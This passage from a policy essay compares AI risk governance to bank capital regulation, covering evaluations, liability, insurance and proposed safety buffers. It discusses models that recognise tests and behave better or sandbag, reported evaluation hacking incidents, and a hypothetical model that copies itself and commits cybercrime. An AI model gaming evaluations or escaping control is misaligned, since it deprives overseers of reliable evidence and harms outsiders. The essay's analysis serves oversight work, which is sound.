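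Even a long record of outcomes would do little to test a rating such as "very low". An exception on a trading desk is a loss above a stated figure, but no developer has stated how many incidents, or of what kind, would prove such a rating wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks the field needs to produce far more evidence before anyone can usefully audit these claims.

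### Incidents, near misses and misuse

Smaller failures happen often enough to be counted. Anthropic found its three hacking incidents in a review of 141,006 evaluation runs, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. If the runs were independent and alike, the true rate would probably lie between 1 in 228,000 and 1 in 16,000. But a follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models, period and types of evaluation the runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that there were no other incidents. The answers could change the rate a great deal. For example, if only 1,000 of the runs gave a model both an opportunity and a reason to attack a website, the relevant rate would be 3 in 1,000.

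Near misses can test part of a risk estimate. According to The Next Web, Anthropic left biological-weapons filters off for eleven months, on 133 million contractor conversations that they should have covered. The episode is evidence about how long a safeguard can be off before anyone notices. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, because contractors are not a fair sample of people who want to build a weapon. Anthropic's breakdown of misalignment risk includes the share of harm that safeguards fail to stop, and a regulator could check that kind of factor against such failures.

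The developer that searches its records hardest will find the most incidents, so a regulator that counted only those incidents would reward developers for not looking. Basel's trading rule addresses a similar problem with missing data by counting any day without a usable figure as an exception. An AI regulator could likewise count runs that a developer failed to log or review as failures.

Records of misuse come closer to real outcomes. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 through August 2026 and tries to measure uplift, meaning how much more harm people did with AI than they would have without it. Nobody can observe what the same criminals would have done without AI, and a company can only describe the misuse it has detected. Still, if a developer predicted how often and how seriously people would misuse a new model for cybercrime,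 outsiders could check the prediction within months because cybercrime is common, but they could not do the same for biological attacks.

### Tests that nearly every new model passes

Because relevant events are scarce, developers rely mainly on tests of what their models can do. If a model fails tests of whether it can help build a weapon, developers can argue that it won't help anyone build one, whatever the user asks. They can't make this argument once a model passes. A test that every new model passes is saturated, meaning it no longer shows how far a model's ability extends beyond the test or whether the model is better than the previous one.

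In its February risk report, Anthropic already hoped to find new ways to assess research ability as its existing methods saturated. By August the best of its task-based tests had saturated, and the company was noticeably less sure of its rating for automated research, as a cybersecurity blogger pointed out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR has had the same trouble with its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. Even the larger set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. METR estimated the horizon of one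 such model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729.

As the difficult tasks ran out, statistical choices began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the estimated speed of progress barely changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that advancing from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A rule that imposed duties at a fixed time horizon would therefore depend heavily on how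 the evaluator did the statistics, and a rule based on the rate of progress would be more reliable.

In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. Models still fail some of the new tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But people have to grade this task by judgment. A developer that graded its own model this way would have the same discretion that German loan officers had when they rated the quality of a company's management.

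Test scores can also exaggerate what models do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from general capability scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Scoring forecasts of the next model

A developer could make its judgment easier to test by publishing forecasts before it evaluates a new model. It might predict the model's test scores, the number of incidents in its first three months, or how much the model will speed up the company's research. These outcomes can be observed far more often than catastrophes, so errors are easier to detect. Suppose a developer forecasts a 10% chance for each of 100 events, when the true chance is 20%. A regulator that flagged developers when 15 or more of the events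 occurred would catch this one 92% of the time, and would wrongly flag an accurate one 7% of the time. The traffic-light rule for banks misses a twofold error in 44% of years. The advantage would be smaller in practice, because forecasts about a single model tend to be right or wrong together.

Recent forecasts have tended to be too low. Cotra made predictions for 2026 on 14 January. The following month, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026) said that those for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In November, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and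 that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and METR's range went as low as 1.3. Neither forecaster was selling a model, so a developer's estimates could easily be too low even without a commercial motive.

Banks have a similar test. Besides counting exceptions, the current Basel Committee rule compares the daily profit or loss that a trading desk's risk model calculates with the figure the bank gets by revaluing the same positions in full. To pass comfortably, the desk needs a rank correlation above 0.80 between the two, and their distributions must also be similar. The comparison uses all 250 days, including ordinary ones, instead of only the few with extreme losses.

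A model can perform well on ordinary days and still fail on the worst ones. The banks that Begley and colleagues studied had very few exceptions until the crisis, and then far too many. Similarly, a developer that accurately predicts its models' test scores has shown that it understands its models fairly well, but not that it can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

### Models that recognise a test

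A company can make its accounts look better to get a loan, but the loan itself cannot respond to being assessed. An AI model can sometimes work out that it is in a test, perhaps because the task is suspiciously tidy or the people in it are obviously invented, and it may then behave differently. It might behave better than it would in real use, or it might perform worse than it can and so appear less dangerous, which researchers call sandbagging. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because a model trained partly on situations that resemble tests may learn to behave well in those situations. Cotra notes that companies report good results on tests of whether models share their makers' aims, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests.

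Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August assessment of misalignment, and accepts that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. Running more trials would reduce random error, but it would not remove a consistent difference between tests and real use. If a model could always recognise a test, 30,000 clean runs would show that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests, but not how it behaves in real use.

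The car industry offers a closer precedent than banking. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road and found that they polluted more there than in the tests. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deception on purpose, while an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without its developer's knowledge. Evaluators can check for this in a similar way, by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work, using logs that mostly belong to the developer.

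## Who bears the loss when an assessment is wrong

If neither past events nor tests can show whether an estimate is right, a regulator has to rely partly on the firm wanting to get it right. A firm has the strongest reason to be accurate when it bears the losses from its own mistakes. Regulators thought banks bore their own losses, and the case for internal models depended on this.

### Why regulators expected honest models

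A bank's owners take the first losses, so they should want to know the real risks. Its lenders lose next, and they can charge more or withdraw their money if they doubt the bank's figures. Managers also need accurate estimates, because a bank that underestimates risk lends to the wrong borrowers and charges them too little. This reasoning is sensible, but a manager who wants an accurate estimate for pricing a loan may still prefer to report a lower one. It also assumes that whoever gains from a risk bears the losses, and limited liability, deposit insurance and expected bailouts all weaken that link.

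Limited liability means that owners can lose only what they invested. If a bank's assets are worth A and it owes D, its owners' stake is worth A − D if A is larger than D and nothing otherwise. Since the work of Robert Merton in the 1970s, economists have described this stake as a call option, a right to buy the assets for D. The option becomes more valuable as the future value of the assets becomes more uncertain, because its holder keeps the gains above D while someone else bears the losses below it.

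The bank with $1,000 million of assets and $50 million of capital owes its lenders $950 million. Ignoring interest, if it makes safe loans, its owners still have $50 million next year. Suppose it could instead make loans with an equal chance of being worth $1,100 million or $880 million. These loans are worth $990 million on average, which is $10 million less than the safe ones. But the owners would get either $150 million or nothing, an average of $75 million, so they prefer the risky loans. The lenders would have a 50% chance of losing $70 million.

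Lenders who expected this would demand a promise of $1,020 million instead of $950 million, to make up for the bad outcome. That would leave the owners with $40 million on average, and they would choose the safe loans. Insured depositors don't demand more, because they get their money back either way. The deposit insurer could charge the bank for the extra risk, but it would first have to know how large the risk was. Large lenders who expect a government rescue also have less reason to check how risky the bank is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail, and that they often don't charge for this protection.

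The owners in this example would prefer the safe loans if they had more than $100 million of capital in the bank. With $150 million, the risky loans would leave them with $140 million on average, less than the safe ones would. The capital requirement is therefore a large part of what makes owners careful, and a bank can reduce it by using an internal model that estimates low risk. A low estimate weakens the owners' incentive to estimate risk accurately. This fits the evidence from Germany and from trading desks that banks short of capital underestimated risk the most.

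### Harm larger than the company

An AI developer could harm people who never dealt with it, and the damage could be many times what the company is worth. A company that cannot pay all the damages a court might order is called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $5 billion because they can lose no more than the company's value.

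In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that care, and L is the harm. An owner whose assets y are less than L instead minimises x + p(x)y. For example, suppose that spending x billion dollars on safeguards lowers the chance of catastrophe to 1% ÷ (1 + x).

| Spending on safeguards | Chance of catastrophe | Spending plus society's expected loss | Spending plus owners' expected loss |
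|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $100bn | $5bn |
| $1.2bn | 0.45% | $46.7bn | $3.5bn |
| $9bn | 0.1% | $19bn | $9.5bn |

Spending $9 billion would be best for society, but the developer's owners do best by spending about $1.2 billion. The other $7.8 billion would prevent about $35 billion of expected harm while saving the owners only $1.8 billion. The formula for the safeguards is invented, but the gap would appear with any safeguards that keep reducing the risk as spending rises.

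The same gap affects how much the owners care about an accurate assessment. If releasing the model earns them $10 billion, they gain from the release whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. If nobody else benefits, society gains only when the chance is below 0.1%. Users may also benefit greatly, but even a total benefit of $100 billion would raise society's limit only to 1%, half the owners' limit. The owners would release the model whether an assessment put the risk at 0.05% or 1.5%, so they would have little financial reason to pay for a better one.

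Whether real developers are in this position depends on the size of the harm. Trout finds little evidence that the major ones are judgment-proof in the traditional sense. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's October share filing that it had $131 billion on hand, 131 times the $1 billion damage level in California's law. It also had about $800 billion of computing commitments, and if it failed, those suppliers could compete with victims for its money. The judgment-proof problem is still mainly about extreme cases. Bank regulators could fix the owners' incentives in the earlier example by requiring about $50 million more capital, but a developer's owners would need $10 trillion to cover the whole loss in the extreme case.

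### Competition between developers

A company can also fail because a rival overtakes it. In a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which Trout describes, a company that mainly fears this kind of failure takes even less care than the judgment-proof problem alone would predict. But if it mainly fears ruin from an accident, it may take more care than is efficient, because it would lose its future profits as well as its present assets.

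Frontier developers look more like the second kind. Suppose installing the $9 billion of safeguards delays a release, and the delay adds five percentage points to the chance of losing half the company's value to a rival. The delay costs the owners $12.5 billion on average, more than twice their expected loss from a catastrophe with no safeguards. Trout adds that safety research costs a lot up front and that competitors can often use the results, which gives each developer a reason to leave the research to others.

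In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its explanation that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This explanation has some merit, because a pause prevents less harm if a rival would soon cause the same harm anyway. But every developer can make the same argument. In its October filing, Anthropic told investors that holding back a model for safety could hurt its competitive position (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It still paused general releases the next month, so a developer can sometimes resist the pressure.

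### Liability for accidents and near misses

Under ordinary negligence law, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that this rule partly offsets the judgment-proof problem, because a careful company escapes liability. That incentive is too weak in the example, where the developer would rather bear a total cost of about $3.5 billion than spend $9 billion to be safe from lawsuits. A company worth more than $2.5 trillion would spend the $9 billion. A court must also decide what counts as reasonable care, and the most detailed standards for frontier AI are the ones developers wrote for themselves.

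The law professor Gabriel Weil wants developers to pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careful, which lawyers call strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. One advantage is that a flattering risk report would no longer help a developer in court. The main weakness is that a company's owners still can't lose more than their stake in it.

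Weil proposes making developers pay extra for near misses, smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a much larger one. In the example, the owners ignore $95 billion of expected harm. If there were a 50% chance that the same fault would first cause an accident the company could pay for, a court could award $190 billion in punitive damages for it, raising the owners' expected loss by the missing $95 billion. If the chance were only 10%, the damages would have to be $950 billion, which the company doesn't have. In this example, punitive damages can make up the full $95 billion only if a near miss is at least 19% likely.

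Weil concedes that the scheme would work poorly if developers expected few such warnings. Critics also worry that developers would prevent the small accidents and leave the large risk in place. One reply, from a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, is that damages should depend heavily on how far preventing the small accident would also reduce the large risk. A court would need a good risk model to calculate that, and nobody yet knows how to make that kind of estimate. American courts are also unlikely to award such sums, since the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. A developer that could owe $190 billion for a near miss would also have a powerful reason not to search its logs for near misses.

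Liability doesn't solve the problem of competition either. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that if a developer makes its rivals hurry and they cause harm as a result, courts could not sensibly hold that developer liable for the harm.

### Insurance

Another remedy is to require developers to buy insurance before they train or release a dangerous model. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) includes this among changes that would need legislation. Weil has since proposed that the required cover grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk on the plan.

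Insurance makes a developer pay now for a loss that may come much later. If the insurer could see the developer's safeguards and set the premium equal to the expected loss, full cover in the example would cost $100 billion without safeguards and $10 billion if the developer spent $9 billion on them. The developer would then choose to spend the $9 billion. But if the insurer can't see the safeguards and charges the same premium regardless, a fully insured company has no reason to take care, as Shavell shows. The chance of catastrophe in the example would then be 1%, more than double what it would be with no insurance. An insurer would therefore need to judge a developer's safeguards about as well as a supervisor would, with the same scarce evidence.

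Insurers are reluctant to cover losses from AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. Many policies still don't mention AI, which leaves businesses unsure whether they are covered (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). These policies are mostly for businesses that use AI. Developers have some cover, but it is small compared with the risks. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that people familiar with OpenAI's policy put its cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, though another person said it was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.003% of the harm in the example. In the same article, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers lack the capacity to cover model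 providers and can't afford one mistake that causes losses everywhere at once. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a severe incident.

Specialist companies are trying to fill part of the gap, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. Trout argues for a system closer to the one for American nuclear power. Each reactor operator must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund of up to roughly $16 billion. Under Trout's proposal, the major AI developers would have to insure only against catastrophes, preferably through a single insurer that they own together. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owns.

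A joint insurer would have no stake in which developer won the race, and it could pay for safety research that benefits them all. Each developer would also stand to lose money from its rivals' accidents, so it would have a reason to ask about their safeguards. American car insurers similarly fund a research institute together, which rates how well cars protect people in crashes, but they have frequent crashes to learn from. By Trout's account, the nuclear scheme charges operators essentially flat rates, which gives them little reward for extra care. The pool would also be too small for the worst cases, since five developers worth $500 billion each could cover at most a quarter of a $10 trillion loss. Trout limits the argument to accidents and leaves out deliberate attacks and misuse, which would exclude much of the danger from biological weapons.

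### Holding executives responsible

Shavell also considers criminal penalties, because the threat of prison can deter people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit. British bank regulators have used a milder form of personal accountability since 2016. Banks must name a senior manager responsible for each important area, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area.

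A penalty for causing an AI catastrophe would probably achieve little. Trout cites research showing that managers hold their posts for only a few years and answer for quarterly results, so they often give little weight to very rare accidents. A penalty for signing a misleading assessment is more promising, because a regulator could discover the deception without waiting for a disaster. It would still miss small omissions like those German loan officers could make, because an executive could honestly sign a report built on many of them.

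### What developers already stand to lose

Developers can reply that they have plenty to lose even without these schemes. A serious failure could drive away customers, staff and investors, and lead the government to act against them. Some of these losses are large. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the US Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. But that loss followed a dispute over military use of Claude, not a mistaken risk assessment. A government can punish a developer for reasons unrelated to safety, or even for being too cautious.

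Customers are the most reliable source of discipline. If a coding agent keeps deleting its users' files, they will notice and buy a different one. Trout finds that markets generally supply much of the discipline that liability would when a product harms the people who bought it, and much less when it harms outsiders. One of Trout's examples of harm to outsiders is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. In that case, no customer has bought a faulty product. The scandal might still hurt the developer, but its rivals would suffer too, so each developer has less reason to pay to prevent it.

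Staff can object before any harm occurs, and they know more than customers do. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and that several colleagues publicly supported his warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Losing people like this would hurt a developer, but Hubinger stayed, and employees who believe that a less careful company would otherwise take the lead have a reason to keep working.

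Existing pressures therefore work best on harms that are frequent, easy to trace and borne by customers, and worst on rare catastrophes that hit outsiders, which are the main subject of developers' risk reports. The worst of these catastrophes would kill everyone, including the developers' executives, which gives the executives a reason to be careful that bank owners never had. But self-interest leads them to count only their own lives, and no court would exist afterward to hold them liable for the other deaths.

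## Capital charges and release decisions as outputs

How much a firm gains from understating its risk also depends on how the estimate is used. A bank's estimate determines how much capital it must hold, an amount that rises and falls smoothly with the estimated risk. A developer's estimate usually informs a yes-or-no decision on releasing a model or using it internally.

### From a default estimate to a capital charge

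The formula for bank lending rests on a simple picture of a borrower. A company defaults when the value of its assets falls below a threshold, and that value depends partly on the company's own luck and partly on the economy. In a bank with very many small loans, the borrowers' individual luck cancels out and only the economy matters, according to *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee, 2005). The formula therefore needs only one bad scenario, the once-in-a-thousand-years slump. In a more compact form than before, the capital requirement per dollar lent is:

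K = L × (D − PD) × m

D is the default rate in that terrible year. As before, L is the share lost on a default, PD the probability of default, m the adjustment for length and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For a loan to a large company with 2.5 years to run, the regulators' formulas for D and m are:

D = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × 3.09) ÷ √(1 − R)], with R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)

m = 1 ÷ (1 − 1.5b), with b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

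The 3.09 is how many standard deviations below normal the economy falls in that year. R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the economy. It runs from 12% for the riskiest companies to 24% for the safest, because risky companies can fail at any time for their own reasons, while safe ones fail mostly in a slump. The two estimates below are for the same loan, with a loss of 45 cents on each defaulted dollar.

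| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Link with the economy (R) | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Default rate in the terrible year (D) | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss per $100 lent in that year | $6.31 | $4.40 |
| Minus the loss in an average year | $0.45 | $0.23 |
| Adjustment for length (m) | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital per $100 lent | $7.39 | $5.57 |
| Risk weight (capital ÷ 8%) | 92.3% | 69.6% |

These weights match those in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). Under the current rules, set out in the Committee's *IRB approach*, banks that don't estimate the loss themselves assume they lose 40 cents on the dollar for ordinary companies, which lowers both weights by a ninth.

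Halving the estimate reduces the capital by only a quarter, but makes the capital much more likely to run out. If the true probability of default on a one-year loan, for which m is 1, is 1% but the bank reports 0.5%, its capital would run out about once in 250 years instead of once in a thousand. The Committee expected some errors of this kind and chose the once-in-a-thousand-years standard partly to protect against them.

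### Small savings and single decisions

Under this formula, every small understatement of risk saves the bank money. A bank that reports a 0.9% probability of default instead of 1% needs $7.11 of capital per $100 lent instead of $7.39. No single loan matters much, so a supervisor has to worry about slightly low estimates across all the bank's loans.

Honest errors do less damage because they partly cancel. Suppose all of a bank's borrowers have a 1% probability of default, but the bank rates half of them at 0.5% and half at 1.5%. Their official risk weights are 69.6% and 105.6%, which average 87.6%, only about 5% below the correct figure. The errors don't cancel fully because the risk-weight curve flattens as risk rises, so underestimating a borrower's risk reduces required capital more than overestimating it by the same amount increases it. If the bank rated every borrower at 0.5%, its required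 capital would be 25% too low, however many loans it had.

A bank can also repair a shortfall. Suppose the bank in the opening example, which has $50 million of capital, has used its 0.5% estimate to expand its company loans to $826 million. If the supervisor corrects the estimate to 1%, the bank needs $65 million of capital. It can sell $15 million of new shares or shrink those loans by about $203 million. Both are hard in a crisis, when investors doubt every bank. But the supervisor can give the bank time, and if the loans haven't yet gone bad, depositors may lose nothing from the mistake.

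A gate concentrates the temptation to understate risk on models just over the threshold. Suppose a developer's model gets a danger score from 0 to 100, and the developer can lower any score by five points without anyone noticing. Under a charge of $100 million per point, this saves $500 million for almost any model. If a gate instead blocks models scoring 50 or more, and a release is worth $10 billion, lowering the score gains nothing for a model at 30 or 80 but $10 billion for a model at 52. If scores were spread evenly, the average gain would be about the same under both rules, but under the gate only one model in twenty would gain anything.

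A regulator could therefore concentrate its checks near the threshold. But a developer's models tend to become more capable with each generation, so most developers will eventually have one just above the threshold. A bank's loans, by contrast, are spread over the whole range of risk at any time.

Errors in release decisions don't average out, because wrongly blocking a safe model does not offset releasing a dangerous one. If each assessment of a dangerous model has an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing it, and developers assess five such models, there is a 41% chance that at least one is cleared. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, its developer can't recall it. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw it, though perhaps not before it causes harm.

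Gates still have a large advantage because a developer can't pay to get past them. A charge lets the firm decide whether the activity is worth the price, which works well when harm grows gradually. If harm jumps once a model passes some level of ability, a charge that is slightly too low could allow a catastrophe. The economist Martin Weitzman made the general argument in 1974 that a fixed limit tends to be safer than a price when damage rises steeply.

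The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) combines a yes-or-no decision with graded risk tiers. Signatories define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable after adding a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that fail to draw out an ability, safeguards that people get around, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Allowing for past accuracy resembles the traffic-light rule for trading models, but the Code doesn't specify how much past errors should widen the margin.

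Signatories must also describe the safeguards they would need at each tier, as set out in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of that part of the Code. If a model fails its assessment, the developer can restrict it, withdraw it or add safeguards, and then reassess it. So a developer often decides how much protection a model needs before release, as well as whether to release it. The steps between tiers are still large, and understating the risk of a model just above a threshold can remove a whole set of obligations.

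In June, Anthropic proposed giving the US government legal authority to block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques a weaker framework built around mandatory testing before release. Under that framework, the federal testing body, CAISI, could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concludes that the testing requirement would constrain releases only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. Bank rules instead put the burden of delay on the bank, which keeps using the standard weights until the supervisor approves its model.

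### Mehta's safety buffers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, by Pranav Mehta of MATS Research, is the most detailed attempt to give AI something like a capital charge. Its scheme covers the models that developers use internally. It has a reporting system for dangerous findings and "buffers", controls that tighten as three measurements get worse.

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

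ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computation used to train the model, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach. A and R each run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level yet seen in the industry. (This R is unrelated to the R in the bank formula.) A model sealed off from everything would score almost zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum R for very capable models.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have attacked the model to find its faults:

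CRTH = Σ (hours × independence × access)

The sum runs over all the evaluators. An hour counts in full only if the evaluator is fully independent and can examine the model's internals. An evaluator who can only send the model questions gets an access weight of 0.2.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, for example whether it keeps refusing a harmful request when the user rephrases it. Mehta describes the tests the score would use but gives no formula for combining them.

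Mehta applies all three to an invented "Model X", a research agent with about 400 users inside a company. The model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Its autonomy is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85, and its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. The central estimates give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. The scheme instead uses the top of each range, so that whatever a developer leaves unclear raises the ECAR. The result is 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts Model X in the strictest tier, which begins at 5 × 10²⁵.

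The range for reach affects the upper figure more than the range for autonomy does. Mehta instead blames the developer's partial disclosure of the model's tools, which widened the range for autonomy. If the developer proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the upper figure would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵, just inside the strictest tier. If it proved that reach was exactly 0.15, the figure would fall to 3.8 × 10²⁵, even with autonomy at its maximum.

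The testing score shows how the weights work.

| Evaluator | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. Closing the gap would take 1,373 more hours from the company's own team, 1,030 from the institute with its present access, or 412 from the institute with full access. The formula therefore rewards a developer for giving outside evaluators access. It doesn't account for what evaluators find, so a thousand hours that turn up nothing count the same as a thousand that reveal ten serious faults.

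Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75. The company must therefore isolate the model from most of the network, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, add no users or tools, and pay for more independent testing. Mehta says all the thresholds are illustrative.

These controls are more graduated than a ban, because researchers can keep using the model. But unlike a bank's capital requirement, which estimates a loss in dollars using correlations that supervisors fitted to years of default records, ECAR doesn't estimate a loss, and nobody has outcomes to fit it to. Its scores for autonomy and reach are also relative to the rest of the industry. If another company built an agent with twice the autonomy of the industry's current leader, Model X's autonomy score would fall from 0.70 to 0.35, halving its ECAR even though it was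 as dangerous as before. Mehta considers this re-anchoring appropriate for a system that monitors the whole industry, but it would loosen the controls on existing models whenever the frontier advanced.

The three measurements replace only one part of the bank rules. Mehta finds AI counterparts for six.

| Bank rule | Proposed AI counterpart | What exists already, according to Mehta |
|---|---|---|
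| Capital based on risk-weighted assets | Controls based on the three measurements | Nothing equivalent |
| Stricter rules for banks whose failure would endanger the system | Stricter rules for "systemically important" AI developers | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
| Extra capital during credit booms | Tighter controls when abilities surge across the industry | Nothing |
| Public disclosure | Published computing use, safety results and incidents | Partial versions, including system cards |
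| "Living wills" for closing a failed bank safely | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model | Partial: early company promises to pause, which Anthropic has since replaced |
| Central banks' technical staff | A government unit that can check developers' claims | Units in Britain, the United States and the EU |

The third row has no close equivalent in current AI policy. Regulators would track test results and how fast the leading developers' combined ECAR was growing, and would have to explain publicly whether they were tightening controls in response. The recent acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic is the sort of surge Mehta has in mind. The extra controls would apply to every leading developer at once, so slowing down would put any one of them at less of a competitive disadvantage.

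Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks fails in several ways. AI capability has no equivalent of a balance sheet that accountants can audit, and no market reprices a developer's risk every day as investors do a bank's. An AI system's abilities can change within weeks, much faster than a credit cycle, which lasts years. There is also no emergency remedy for a misaligned system that is spreading, comparable to a central bank's loan to a failing bank.

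Mehta acknowledges that a critic could conclude the scheme would give false assurance, because it would resemble bank regulation but lack the conditions that make it work. The reply is that the three measurements are provisional and that pilot exercises would test and correct them. That would be a reasonable way to start a pilot, but the exercises Mehta proposes mostly measure how fast people respond to an incident. They could show that the reporting system works without showing that a model with a high ECAR is more dangerous than one with a low ECAR. Developers would also have the same reasons as banks to choose favourable inputs, which is why Mehta wants a standardised figure beside the developer's own.

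### Reserves and safety spending

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Peter Chatwell, a former trader who now works on explainable AI, proposed that developers hold money in reserve in proportion to the risk that their models are misaligned. As an illustration, the reserve would be 1% to 3% of the revenue from a narrow system with mostly provable outputs, 5% to 10% for a general model that had passed outside testing, and 20% to 35% or more for a highly capable model whose reasoning nobody could verify.

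Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year from a model in the highest class and must reserve 30% of it, or $15 billion. That is 0.15% of the $10 trillion harm considered earlier, so the reserve could not pay for a catastrophe. But it could still give the developer a substantial financial reason to invest in safety. If better evidence of safety reduced the reserve to 10%, the developer would free $10 billion, which would be worth $1 billion a year at a 10% annual cost of capital.

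A reader objected that people who worry about misalignment mostly fear extinction, while bank capital exists to cover financial losses. Chatwell agreed that non-financial harms matter more, but answered that policymakers can control financial cost, and that it is "probably the only stick they have to hand". Chatwell overlooks policymakers' power to restrict a release. The reserve would also depend on revenue, so a company would need no reserve for a model it used only for its own research, even if that model were its most dangerous.

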